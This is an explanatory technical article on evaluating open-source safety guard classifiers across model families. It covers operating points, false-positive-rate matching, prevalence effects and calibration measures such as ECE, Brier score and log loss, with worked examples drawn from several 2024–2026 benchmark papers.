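# Reporting safety classifier results across model families: grouping by family and checking calibration

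## What does a guard model benchmark measure, and what counts as a model family?

A guard model is a classifier, usually a fine-tuned language model, that labels text going into or coming out of a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Operators run it alongside the main model so that the system can refuse a flagged request before the main model answers, or withhold a flagged answer. Researchers also use guards for measurement, such as counting how many attempts to trick a chatbot into harmful output succeeded. Well-known guards include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and WildGuard, from the research institute Ai2. Several come in more than one size or version, and benchmark tables rank them all together.

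A guard benchmark is a set of prompts or responses, each labelled safe or unsafe. It measures how often a guard's verdicts agree with those labels, which may come from people or other models. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 guards over 79,331 items. For the 67,521 items from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, the label depended on whether a separate toxicity classifier, the Perspective API, scored the item above 0.5. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, used a majority vote of three large language models. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, had at least two people annotate each prompt selected by an automatic screen, and they point out that a prompt about same-sex marriage may call for one label in Singapore and another in Taiwan. A guard can lose points on any of these sets merely because its developer's policy differs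 from the one used for labelling.

Guards do two jobs, and the same conversation can have a different correct label in each. In prompt classification, the guard reads only the user's request and judges whether it is unsafe. In response classification, it reads both the request and the chatbot's response, and judges the response. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, write these as $p(Y \mid X)$ and $p(Y \mid X, R)$, where $X$ is the request, $R$ the response and $Y$ the label. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks how to hide mace from airport security and the chatbot declines, so the prompt is unsafe and the response is safe. Wu and colleagues also had guards judge the reasoning text that some models write before they answer. In the mace example, the model worked through concealment methods in its reasoning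 and then refused. Of the 18 guards they tested, 14 did best on prompts, next best on final responses and worst on reasoning.

A good result on prompts is weak evidence about responses. Liu and colleagues tested a guard called MD-Judge only on responses, because its developers had trained it for that. Harsh and colleagues ran a guard of the same name on prompts, where it came fourth of 14. The two tasks also overlap, because the prompt can affect a guard's verdict on the response. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) found that this happened with WildGuard in about 30% of cases, compared with 6% for their own guard.

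### From a verdict to a score

Most guards answer in words. Mozilla's documentation page *Llama Guard* gives the format for Meta's guard: "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes for the hazard categories, such as S1 for violent crimes. A word is enough to block or allow a message, but many benchmark metrics need a number. The guard's internals supply one. Before a language model emits a token it assigns every token in its vocabulary a logit, a raw score that the softmax function converts into a probability. Liu and colleagues keep the logits of the two verdict tokens, discard the rest and renormalise:

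$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

The result $s$ is the unsafe score, which depends only on the gap between the two logits. Equal logits give 0.5, a gap of 2 in favour of "unsafe" gives 0.88, and a gap of 4.6 gives 0.99. Choosing the more likely of the two words is the same as flagging everything that scores above 0.5. The same formula works for guards with a different vocabulary, using tokens such as "yes" and "no" or "harmful" and "unharmful".

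Variants of this score give slightly different values. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2025) add up the probabilities of all the top-ranked tokens that contain "yes" or "no", so that capitalisation and spacing do not matter. In *TWGuard*, Chu and colleagues take the probability of the verdict token the guard emitted, from the softmax over the whole vocabulary, and subtract it from one when the verdict is "safe". Suppose a guard puts 90% on "safe", 6% on "unsafe" and 4% on other tokens. The renormalised score is 0.0625, while the *TWGuard* score is 0.10. Both leave the verdict at "safe", but a cut-off of 0.08 would flag the item only under the *TWGuard* score.

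A guard model can produce a score without using a verdict token. LLaDA-Guard, built by Lek and colleagues, hides parts of the text and computes a log-likelihood for how well it reconstructs them, once with the label "safe" in view and once with "unsafe". The unsafe score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, passed through a sigmoid function. This assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common.

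Some guards have no such score. Commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Azure and Perspective return numbers without logits, and Liu and colleagues left them out because one cannot simply read those numbers as probabilities. Guards that reason before they answer, such as the open-weight *GuardReasoner* (2025), do have logits for the verdict, but those logits depend on the reasoning the guard generated in that run. *PSRT* (2025) treats the reasoning as a latent variable, so the guard's probability for a prompt is an average over all the reasoning it might have produced, of which a single run gives one sample.

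Sometimes a score is missing only because the software doesn't return it. Mozilla's wrapper for Llama Guard returns no score, although Liu and colleagues computed scores for three versions of the model. An evaluator who uses the wrapper can compare only verdicts.

### Counting the errors

Chu and colleagues report enough about one run to rebuild its confusion matrix, the table of outcomes. In that run, they tested Llama-Guard-3-8B on 665 prompts from Taiwan, of which 133 were unsafe.

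| | Verdict "unsafe" | Verdict "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 75 | 58 | 133 |
| Safe prompts | 14 | 518 | 532 |
| Total | 89 | 576 | 665 |

Recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the guard flags, 75 of 133, or 56%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe prompts that it flags, 14 of 532, or 2.6%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 75 of 89, or 84%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, twice their product divided by their sum, and comes to 0.68. F1 leaves out the 518 safe prompts that the guard let through. Plain accuracy includes them and comes to 89%, but a guard that never flagged anything would reach 80% on the same prompts.

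All of these figures were measured at one threshold, the unsafe score above which an item is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe items but also blocks more safe ones. The recall and FPR at the threshold in use, 56% and 2.6% in this run, are the guard's operating point. A rule about labels can also set the operating point. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", and the evaluator decides whether it counts as unsafe. In the same study, counting it as unsafe roughly tripled the FPR.

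The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does not depend on a chosen threshold. The evaluator plots precision against recall at every threshold and measures the area under the curve. The result is high whenever unsafe items score above safe ones, whatever the scores themselves are. A guard can therefore have a high AUPRC and still be close to useless at its default threshold. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of chatbot responses, Lek and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 0.91 for the smallest ShieldGemma but an F1 of only 0.26 at a threshold of 0.5. Most likely, ShieldGemma ranked the responses in roughly the right order but scored most of the unsafe ones below 0.5.

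Prevalence is the share of unsafe items in a test set or in real traffic. It was 20% in the run above and 7.18% in the larger pool behind it, which Chu and colleagues composed to resemble real conversations. Among the prompts of *TRACE* it was 57%. Recall and FPR do not move with prevalence, so long as the unsafe and the safe items stay the same in kind. Precision does. With $\pi$ for prevalence,

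$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{recall}}{\pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

At the operating point in the table, precision falls from 84% at a prevalence of 20% to 62% at 7.18% and about 18% at 1%. The guard is the same in each case, but at lower prevalence there are more safe messages for it to flag by mistake. F1 and AUPRC also depend on prevalence because both are calculated from precision, and a guard that scored messages at random would have an AUPRC about equal to the prevalence. If one guard has an F1 of 0.75 on one benchmark and another guard has 0.68 on a different benchmark, the scores therefore do not show which guard is better.

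An operator can take the unsafe score at face value only if the guard is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the observed frequency. For example, 90% of the verdicts that a well-calibrated guard gives at 90% confidence are right. None of these metrics measures calibration, and a guard can rank items perfectly while being poorly calibrated. Halving every score leaves the order of the items, and therefore the AUPRC, unchanged, but scores that used to match the observed frequencies now understate the risk by half. The usual summary of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE).

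### Three meanings of "family"

Researchers who compare guards speak of families constantly and seldom define the word. It has at least three senses.

A guard family is a set of guard models that one developer releases as one product line. Padhi and colleagues use the word this way when they compare IBM's guards with the Llama Guard and ShieldGemma families. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Capital One also use it this way when they call the three sizes of DynaGuard, their guard for user-written rules, a family.

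A guard's base lineage is the pretrained model that its developer fine-tuned to make it. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) uses "backbone family" in this sense, and includes one guard in its comparison because that guard shares a backbone with one of the models under study.

A source family is the family of the language model that wrote the response being judged, regardless of how the guard was built. *ProbGuard* (2026) describes a guard built on Qwen3 and tests it on three target models "from different model families", including Llama 3. Liu and colleagues break down their results by ten response models, including Llama 2, Qwen, Vicuna and Zephyr.

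(Security researchers also group attacks into families, and others do the same with datasets. Neither sense matters for what follows.)

On real products the guard family and the base lineage diverge all the time.

| Guard | Developer | Base model | Who states the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3 | NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | NVIDIA |
| Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B | NVIDIA | Gemma 3 4B | Mozilla |
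| Granite Guardian 3.0 | IBM | Granite 3.0 | IBM |
| TWGuard | Chunghwa Telecom | Llama Guard 3 8B | Chunghwa Telecom |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | Alibaba | Qwen3 | Harsh and colleagues |
| DynaGuard (8B) | University of Maryland, Capital One | Qwen3 | Harsh and colleagues |
| DuoGuard (0.5B) | Yihe Deng and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | Harsh and colleagues |
| WildGuard | Ai2 | Mistral 7B | Harsh and colleagues, Wu and colleagues |

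NVIDIA's two Nemotron guards are built on models from different companies. The model card for the larger one, *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3*, lists Meta's Llama 3.1 as its base. Mozilla's page *Nemotron Content Safety* lists Google's Gemma 3 as the base of the smaller one, which can reason before it answers. Llama Guard has always used Meta's own models, but Wu and colleagues note that these range from Llama 2 to Llama 4. Alibaba's guard and DynaGuard are both built on Qwen3, though they have different developers and policies. Chu and colleagues fine-tuned TWGuard from Llama Guard 3, which was already a finished guard, so whether TWGuard belongs in the Llama Guard family depends on the definition of a family.

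A developer's own card or paper is the best evidence for a lineage. The entries for Qwen3Guard, DynaGuard, DuoGuard and WildGuard rest on other teams' lists, which can conflict. For example, Harsh and colleagues give InternLM2 as the base of MD-Judge, while *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* gives Mistral-7B. Both may be right about different releases, since neither work gives a version number and Liu and colleagues tested a version numbered 0.1. Whether MD-Judge can be grouped with WildGuard by lineage therefore depends on which list is used.

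How finely to divide guards into families is also a choice. Harsh and colleagues tested 14 separate guard products. According to their list of base models, these are built on 12 bases if versions of Llama (3.1, 3.2 and 4) and Qwen (2.5 and 3) count separately, or nine if each brand counts once. The 18 guards in *TRACE* belong to nine guard families, and five of the 18 are versions or sizes of Llama Guard.

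*TRACE* also uses Qwen models in every role. Roughly half of its responses came from Qwen3-8B and a modified copy with refusals suppressed. The share is approximate because Wu and colleagues dropped incomplete outputs. Three of the guards tested are Qwen3Guard models, and one of the three language models that voted on the correct labels was Qwen3.5-Plus. "The Qwen family did well on *TRACE*" could therefore refer to the guards or to the models whose text they judged.

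An author has to state which meaning of "family" a result uses, because each is useful for a different question. Grouping by guard family helps someone choose a product. Grouping by base lineage helps show whether a guard's strengths come from its pretrained model or from the safety training on top, and whether two guards are likely to make the same mistakes. Grouping by source family helps show whose chatbot writes less harmful text. There is no standard definition of a "family-aware metric". A workable definition is any result that an evaluator computes or averages by family, under a stated meaning of the word, so that a family with five members does not outweigh a family with one and the differences inside each family stay visible.

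An evaluator can find out which guard family is better by running different guards on the same texts. Comparing how safe different language model families' text is, according to a guard, requires running the same guard on text from each family. In that second experiment, any error the guard makes more often on one model's writing than on another's looks like a difference in safety between the models.

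## Are the guards in a ranking compared at the same operating point?

Guards in a ranking are often compared at different operating points, because developers ship them with different default strictness and evaluators commonly run each guard as shipped. A guard can reach a higher recall because it separates safe from unsafe text better, or because it flags more text of every kind. A table of recall or F1 at default settings combines these two effects.

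A guard's strictness depends partly on the rule that turns its output into a verdict. DuoGuard gives a separate probability for each of 12 risk categories, and Harsh and colleagues counted an item as unsafe if any of them exceeded 0.5, so the guard had 12 chances to flag each item. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever policy the evaluator writes into the prompt. Harsh and colleagues wrote a policy for each risk category they tested, while Chu and colleagues reused Llama Guard's policy.

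The same guard can also be strict on one dataset and lenient on another. NVIDIA's 8B Nemotron guard flagged fewer than 1% of the safe prompts in the Taiwanese test by Chu and colleagues, but about 31% of the safe items in the 14-guard benchmark by Harsh and colleagues (calculated below). gpt-oss-safeguard flagged about 7% of the safe items in both, which was the highest rate of any guard in the Taiwanese test and the lowest in the 14-guard benchmark. On *TRACE*, Wu and colleagues found that the ShieldGemma models' false positive rates were much higher than their false negative rates. The reverse was true of the smallest ShieldGemma in the 14-guard benchmark, where it missed 55% of the unsafe items and flagged only 12% of the safe ones.

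### Fourteen guards ranked by recall

Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop, uses items from four public datasets that concern eight kinds of harm, such as violence, threats and health misinformation. All items are in English, and the guards judged them as prompts. HarmBench (103 items), StrongREJECT (154) and BeaverTails (11,553) contributed only unsafe items. RealToxicityPrompts contributed the remaining unsafe items and all 35,938 safe ones. Of all the items, 54.7% are unsafe.

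The paper ranks the guards by recall because missing harmful content is considered worse than flagging safe content. Qwen3Guard (4B) came first with 83.97%, followed by Nemotron with 77.25% and WildGuard with 73.83%. Llama Guard 4 had 33.32% and gpt-oss-safeguard 24.86%. The paper also reports almost no correlation between a guard's size and its recall, and its authors suspect that developers of larger guards chose more conservative thresholds. If so, the comparison by size, like the ranking, partly reflects how strict each guard's threshold is.

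A program that flagged everything would beat all 14 guards on recall. Its precision would be 54.7%, the share of items that are unsafe, and its F1 would be 0.71, higher than DuoGuard's 0.69. If misses are worse than false alarms, it's reasonable to give recall more weight, but the ranking still has to account for false alarms.

The paper's tables list no FPRs, but recall and precision together determine them. For Qwen3Guard the arithmetic is:

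- Unsafe items caught: 0.8397 × 43,393 ≈ 36,437
- All items flagged: 36,437 ÷ 0.6879 ≈ 52,969
- Safe items flagged: 52,969 − 36,437 = 16,532
- FPR: 16,532 ÷ 35,938 ≈ 46%

The last two columns of the next table come from the same arithmetic. Recall minus FPR, or Youden's J, is zero for a guard that flags at random and one for a perfect guard. The table leaves out four guards, all with a lower J than ShieldGemma.

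| Guard | Recall | Precision | Implied FPR | Recall minus FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4B), "controversial" counted as unsafe | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46.0% | 0.380 |
| Nemotron (8B) | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31.2% | 0.460 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 73.8% | 72.9% | 33.2% | 0.407 |
| MD-Judge (7B) | 70.9% | 73.2% | 31.4% | 0.395 |
| Granite Guardian (8B) | 68.8% | 76.8% | 25.1% | 0.437 |
| DynaGuard | 66.6% | 77.2% | 23.8% | 0.428 |
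| DuoGuard (0.5B) | 63.6% | 76.1% | 24.1% | 0.395 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B), "controversial" counted as safe | 46.8% | 89.1% | 6.9% | 0.399 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 45.5% | 82.2% | 11.9% | 0.336 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11.0% | 0.223 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7.2% | 0.177 |

When the guards are ranked by recall minus false positive rate, Nemotron is first, Granite Guardian is second, and Qwen3Guard falls from first to seventh under the paper's label rule. Qwen3Guard caught 7 percentage points more of the unsafe items than Nemotron, but it also flagged 15 points more of the safe ones.

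A figure in the same paper gives different false-positive counts from the main table for every guard except Qwen3Guard. For Nemotron, the figure implies an FPR of about 39% rather than 31%. The main table is the better source, because its accuracy column and the separate precision values for RealToxicityPrompts also imply 31%. With the figure's counts, Nemotron would still be ahead of Qwen3Guard, but only by 0.383 to 0.378.

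The safe items are a weaker point because they all come from one dataset and most of them are borderline. According to the paper's counts at other cut-offs, only 7,479 of the 35,938 had a toxicity score of 0.3 or lower, so 79% of the "safe" items scored between 0.3 and the labelling cut-off of 0.5. An FPR of 46% on such text is not an estimate of the rate users of an ordinary chatbot would see. Calculated from the published figures, the FPR on the 7,479 milder items is about 25% for Qwen3Guard and 9% for Nemotron.

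Harsh and colleagues repeated their analysis with label cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.7 and found the ranking by recall stable, with Qwen3Guard first each time. The ranking by recall minus FPR is less stable. At a cut-off of 0.3, Qwen3Guard would be second instead of seventh, but Nemotron would still be first. Nemotron's lead over Qwen3Guard is therefore more reliable than Qwen3Guard's seventh place.

### One guard under two label rules

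Qwen3Guard's rank by recall depends on whether its third label, "controversial", counts as unsafe or safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) calls counting it as unsafe strict mode and counting it as safe loose mode. Harsh and colleagues used strict mode, reasoning that a production system has to either block or allow each message. They report that in loose mode, recall would drop from 83.97% to 46.75% and the guard would fall from first place to tenth.

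When the guards are ranked by recall minus FPR, the same switch moves this guard only from seventh place (0.380) to fifth (0.399). The guard separates safe from unsafe text about equally well in either mode, and the switch mainly changes how much text it flags.

Qwen3Guard's two modes also allow a rough comparison at equal FPR. If an operator blocked everything Qwen3Guard labels unsafe, plus a random 62% of what it labels controversial, the FPR would match Nemotron's 31%, and recall would be about 70%, against 77% for Nemotron. At Granite Guardian's FPR of 25%, the same method gives Qwen3Guard a recall of about 64%, against 69% for Granite. Ranking the controversial items by their unsafe scores would probably give higher recall than choosing them at random, so these Qwen3Guard figures are closer to a lower bound than to its best recall.

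Some comparisons need no adjustment for operating point. In loose mode, Qwen3Guard has higher recall and a lower FPR than ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 4 or gpt-oss-safeguard, so it is the better choice on these items however an operator weighs misses against false alarms.

An average over several benchmarks can hide the effect of switching a guard between loose and strict mode. In *YuFeng-XGuard*, Alibaba-AAIG (2026) tested Qwen3Guard in both modes on ten sets of prompts. The 8B version's average F1 was 78.1 in loose mode and 77.7 in strict mode. But strict mode lowered F1 from 81.3 to 63.7 on ToxicChat and raised it from 72.7 to 86.6 on S-Eval. Prevalence probably explains part of this difference, since most messages in ToxicChat are safe, which gives a stricter guard many more chances to flag a safe message by mistake.

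The evaluator can also pick the better mode for each benchmark after seeing the results. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* does this in its averages for Chinese benchmarks, and marks them with an asterisk. Applied to the ten prompt sets in *YuFeng-XGuard*, this method would give the 8B guard an average of 81.9 (calculated here from the published scores). That is nearly four points above either mode, putting it above PolyGuard, a multilingual guard with 79.4. No operator could get 81.9 from a single setting, and switching modes to match it would require knowing in advance which benchmark each message resembles. A ranking should therefore give a guard with two modes a separate row and average for each.

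### Setting every guard to the same false-positive rate

When guards return scores, the evaluator can remove the difference in strictness by setting each guard's threshold so that they all flag the same share of safe messages, and then comparing recall.

1. Choose a target FPR, such as 1%, before looking at any results.
2. Collect benign messages that resemble the traffic the guard will see, and split them into two parts.
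3. Run every guard on the first part and set its threshold so that it flags 1% of those messages. With 1,000 messages, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score.
4. Freeze the thresholds and measure each guard's recall on the unsafe test items.
5. Count how many messages each guard flags in the second part, and report that FPR beside the target.

The idea of comparing recall at a fixed FPR comes from classical statistics. Lek and colleagues cite the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Under this lemma, a test based on the ratio of the two likelihoods has the highest recall of any test with the same FPR, provided that the likelihoods are the true ones. If one guard has 90% recall at a 1% FPR and another has 80% at the same FPR, the first is better at that setting, because its extra recall didn't come from flagging more safe text.

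Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) show in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* what can happen without the benign messages. Their guard scores whole conversations to catch users who spread a harmful request over many harmless-looking turns. They trained two versions on synthetic conversations and set each threshold to reach 90% recall on a validation set that mixed attacks with harmless conversations. On ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations, one version flagged 80% of the ordinary chats and the other flagged all of them.

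The team then reset both thresholds on 1,000 ShareGPT conversations, allowing at most 1% false positives. The first version's threshold rose from 0.509 to 0.774, and its recall on the synthetic test attacks was 64%. The second version's threshold rose only from 0.476 to 0.492, after which it flagged all of the attacks and none of the ordinary chats. It had been unusable at the old threshold because its scores for ordinary chats were just above it.

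This example is good evidence that a threshold tuned for recall can fail on ordinary traffic, but weaker evidence that the reset guard would work in practice. Mishra and colleagues list the second version's recall as 90% at the lower threshold and 100% at the higher one, although raising a threshold can never increase recall on the same items. The 90% is most likely the target rather than a measurement. They also report the FPR on the same 1,000 chats they used to set the threshold, which makes it optimistic. The attacks were synthetic and the ordinary chats were real, so the guard may partly have learned to tell synthetic text from real text.

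A common shortcut is to choose the threshold on the test data. *Gate AI* (2026) compares an attack detector with its competitors by setting the detector's threshold on each dataset to match each competitor's published FPR. The paper acknowledges that this slightly overstates the detector's F1, because the same rows are used to choose the threshold and calculate the score. Where a competitor published no FPR, *Gate AI* assumes 1% and marks those comparisons separately.

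Even with separate data, the match is only approximate. If a guard flags 10 of 1,000 benign messages, the 95% confidence interval for its true FPR runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With 100 messages, a 1% FPR means a single flagged message. Thresholds also go out of date. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines small classifiers that take a language model's internal states as input, and whose thresholds stay fixed when that model is updated. The paper divides the FPR after the update by the target FPR, so a ratio of 1 means the guard is still on target. The same ratio would be useful in a table of guards, because it shows how closely each one met the target FPR.

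The evaluator should calculate the rates by counting verdicts at the chosen threshold. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reexamines 21 classifiers for AI agents whose published rates were interpolated between points on a curve. Direct counting changed the false positive rate (FPR) for 19 of them. In the most striking case, the published FPR was 50%, but direct counting gave 23 of 1,500, or 1.5%.

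### Comparing whole curves

An evaluator who doesn't want to commit to one FPR can plot recall against FPR at every threshold. The resulting receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve doesn't depend on prevalence. If one guard's curve lies above another's everywhere, that guard has higher recall at every FPR. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept.

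The area under the ROC curve summarises the curve in one number, but most of that area lies at FPRs that no operator would tolerate. FPRs from 0% to 1% take up only a hundredth of the horizontal axis. As with AUPRC, a high area doesn't mean that the threshold in use is a good one. In a test by Mishra and colleagues on attacks written by people, the smallest Qwen3Guard had an area of 0.997, but the table lists its FPR as 100% at 90% recall. With an area that high, some threshold must give 90% recall at an FPR of 3% or less, so the problem was probably how the team set the threshold.

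The "ROC-AUC" column in Harsh and colleagues' appendix describes a single operating point rather than a whole curve. For nearly every guard, the value equals (1 + recall − FPR) ÷ 2, which is the result of calculating ROC-AUC from verdicts instead of scores. Nemotron's 0.730, for instance, is (1 + 0.7725 − 0.3121) ÷ 2. Ranking by this column gives the same order as ranking by recall minus FPR, with Nemotron first and Qwen3Guard seventh.

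Ranking guards at a default threshold can give a different order from ranking them by area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), even when both rankings are correct. LLaDA-Guard, from Lek and colleagues, had the best average F1 on benchmarks held out from its training, but only came close to the best average AUPRC. At least one competitor ranked the items better but had a lower F1 because of its threshold.

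### What low prevalence does to a ranking

Matching the FPR shows which guard catches more at a given rate of false alarms, but the right rate depends on how rare unsafe messages are. Chu and colleagues trained three versions of TWGuard and tested them on their 665 Taiwanese prompts, 20% of which are unsafe. They trained one version on data with the natural share of unsafe prompts and the other two on data in which about half the prompts were unsafe, one with extra machine-written examples and one without. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates, assuming 1% of messages are unsafe.

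| Training data | Recall | Safe prompts flagged, of 532 | F1 in the test | Precision at 1% | F1 at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural share of unsafe prompts | 94.0% | 1 | 0.965 | 83% | 0.88 |
| Balanced, with extra examples | 96.2% | 5 | 0.962 | 51% | 0.67 |
| Balanced, without extra examples | 97.7% | 9 | 0.956 | 37% | 0.54 |

The three versions' F1 scores on the test are within 0.01 of one another. At 1% prevalence, however, about one in six of the first version's flags is wrong, compared with nearly two in three of the last version's. Ranking the versions by recall would reverse their order by precision. The difference in precision depends on very few prompts. If the first version had flagged one more safe prompt, its precision at 1% prevalence would be about 72% instead of 83%. A test set with 532 safe prompts is too small to measure an FPR this low, so an operator who expects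 rare attacks needs to test on thousands of benign messages.

Precision falls much further on the 14-guard benchmark, partly because its safe items are so close to the border between safe and unsafe. At 1% prevalence and with the FPRs in the earlier table, precision would be 1.8% for Qwen3Guard in strict mode, 2.4% for Nemotron and 3.0% for Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard 4 would then have a higher F1 than Qwen3Guard, reversing their order in the published results.

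The cost of each error matters as well. Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, $c_m$ the cost of a missed unsafe message and $c_f$ the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per message is

$$\pi \,(1-\text{recall})\, c_m + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}\; c_f$$

A stricter guard B, with higher recall and a higher FPR than guard A, is the cheaper choice when

$$\frac{c_m}{c_f} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{\text{FPR}_B - \text{FPR}_A}{\text{recall}_B - \text{recall}_A}$$

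If B is Qwen3Guard in strict mode and A is Nemotron, the second fraction is 14.8 points divided by 6.7 points, or about 2.2. At the benchmark's own prevalence of 54.7%, Qwen3Guard is the better choice if a miss is more than 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm, a judgment many operators would accept. At 1% prevalence, a miss would have to be about 220 times as bad. That may well be true for messages about building weapons, but it is hard to believe for swear words.

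Recall minus FPR also has a built-in cost assumption. It gives the same order as expected cost only when $\pi c_m = (1-\pi) c_f$, which at 1% prevalence means a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. It is useful for showing that a guard ranked first because it was strict, but an operator who knows the costs and the prevalence should use them to rank guards by expected cost instead.

### The case for default settings

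Testing guards at their default settings makes sense because many operators never change a threshold, so the default operating point is the one their users experience. Some guards offer only that operating point. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark of guards under different safety policies (unrelated to the guard called PolyGuard), covers commercial services such as Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail, many of which return no score. It therefore compares verdicts and reports recall, FPR and F1. It also states that there is no clear evidence that token probabilities from guards such as Llama Guard are calibrated.

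That last objection is to reading a score as a probability, so it doesn't apply to matching FPRs, which uses only the order of the scores.

An evaluator can also report results at both the default threshold and a matched FPR. The default row needs to show recall and FPR side by side, as in *Poly-Guard*, so that readers can see how strict the guard was. A commercial service that returns only verdicts can still be included in the matched row if the other guards return scores. The evaluator can measure the service's FPR on the benign set, set the other guards' thresholds to match it, and compare recall. If the service flags 3% of benign messages, the other guards are set to flag 3% too.

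## How is a guard's calibration measured, and when can two guards be compared on it?

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy. An evaluator can fairly compare two guards on ECE by running both on the same items and deriving their confidence in the same way, provided the test set is large enough and has a realistic mix of safe and unsafe text. ECE figures from different papers rarely meet these conditions. Even a fair comparison doesn't show which guard catches more unsafe text.

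### Calculating ECE

To calculate ECE, an evaluator sorts a guard's verdicts into bins by confidence, such as 90% to 100%. Each bin has a gap between its mean confidence and its accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right. ECE is the average of these gaps, with more weight for bins that hold more items:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

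Here $B_m$ is the set of verdicts in bin $m$, $M$ is the number of bins and $N$ is the number of verdicts. Suppose a guard judges 100 items. On 80 of them its mean confidence is 0.98 and 68 verdicts are right, an accuracy of 0.85. On the other 20 its mean confidence is 0.70 and 13 verdicts are right, an accuracy of 0.65. Then

$$\text{ECE} = 0.8 \times 0.13 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.114$$

or 11.4%. Over all 100 items, the guard's mean confidence is 92.4% and its accuracy is 81%, which is also a difference of 11.4 points. The two figures agree because the guard is overconfident in both bins. When a guard is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is simply its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence can't go above 100%, so the ECE of such a guard can't be higher than its error rate, which is 19% in this example.

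This limit matters because many models are nearly certain of almost every verdict. Their ECE is then close to their error rate, so ranking them by ECE is much the same as ranking them by accuracy. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, July 2026) reports tests of six general-purpose language models and four guards on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public benchmarks. The general-purpose models had to either flag each item or let it through. Gemma-2-9B was wrong on 17.3% of items and had an ECE of 16.8%. Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on 20.5% and had an ECE of 19.5%.

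### Confidence in a verdict and the unsafe score

Standard ECE uses the guard's confidence in the label it chose, not its unsafe score. An unsafe score of 0.90 gives the verdict "unsafe" at 90% confidence, and a score of 0.10 gives "safe" at 90% confidence. Both verdicts go into the same bin, where their calibration errors can cancel.

For example, suppose a guard gives 50 "unsafe" and 50 "safe" verdicts, all at 90% confidence. If 40 of the "unsafe" verdicts and all 50 "safe" verdicts are right, accuracy is 90%, so ECE binned by confidence is zero. But items with an unsafe score of 0.90 are unsafe only 80% of the time, and items with a score of 0.10 are never unsafe. Both groups are off by 10 points, so ECE binned by unsafe score is 10%. An operator who plans to block everything above a certain unsafe score needs this second calculation.

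### Alternatives to ECE

A guard can have a perfect ECE and still be useless. If it gives every item an unsafe score of 0.5 on a test set that is half unsafe, its confidence and accuracy are both 50%, so its ECE is zero. For this reason, Lek and colleagues also report the Brier score and log loss, which depend on how well the scores separate safe from unsafe items as well as on calibration.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the unsafe score and the true label, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Log loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the guard gave the correct label. A guard that always answers 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.69. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes especially heavily. A safe item with an unsafe score of 0.98 has a log loss of 3.9, and one with a score of 0.998 has a log loss of 6.2, although their squared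 errors are nearly the same.

Guards with similar ECE can score very differently on other measures. In Lek and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's NemoGuard had average ECEs of 12.7% and 12.6%. Their Brier scores differed more, at 0.127 and 0.104, and their log losses differed most, at 1.69 and 0.50. Llama Guard 4's log loss was worse than the log loss from always predicting 0.5, probably because it assigned near-total confidence to some wrong answers. All six general-purpose models in *Safety-Flag* also had worse log loss than this constant prediction.

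Lek and colleagues also measure an overconfident error rate, which is the share of all items that a guard gets wrong at more than 90% confidence. If all 80 of the more confident verdicts in the first example were above 90%, the rate would be 12%, since 12 of them are wrong. The rate is useful to an operator who sends only low-confidence verdicts to a human reviewer, because the reviewer never sees the confident mistakes. But a guard that never exceeds 90% confidence has a rate of zero however many mistakes it makes.

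An evaluator can also calculate ECE separately for safe and unsafe items. Hu did this for Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of benign items and missed only 8% of harmful ones. Its ECE was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones, compared with 0.368 overall. Hu's description of the model as almost perfectly calibrated on harmful items is too generous, because a model that confidently flags nearly everything will be confident and right whenever an item is harmful.

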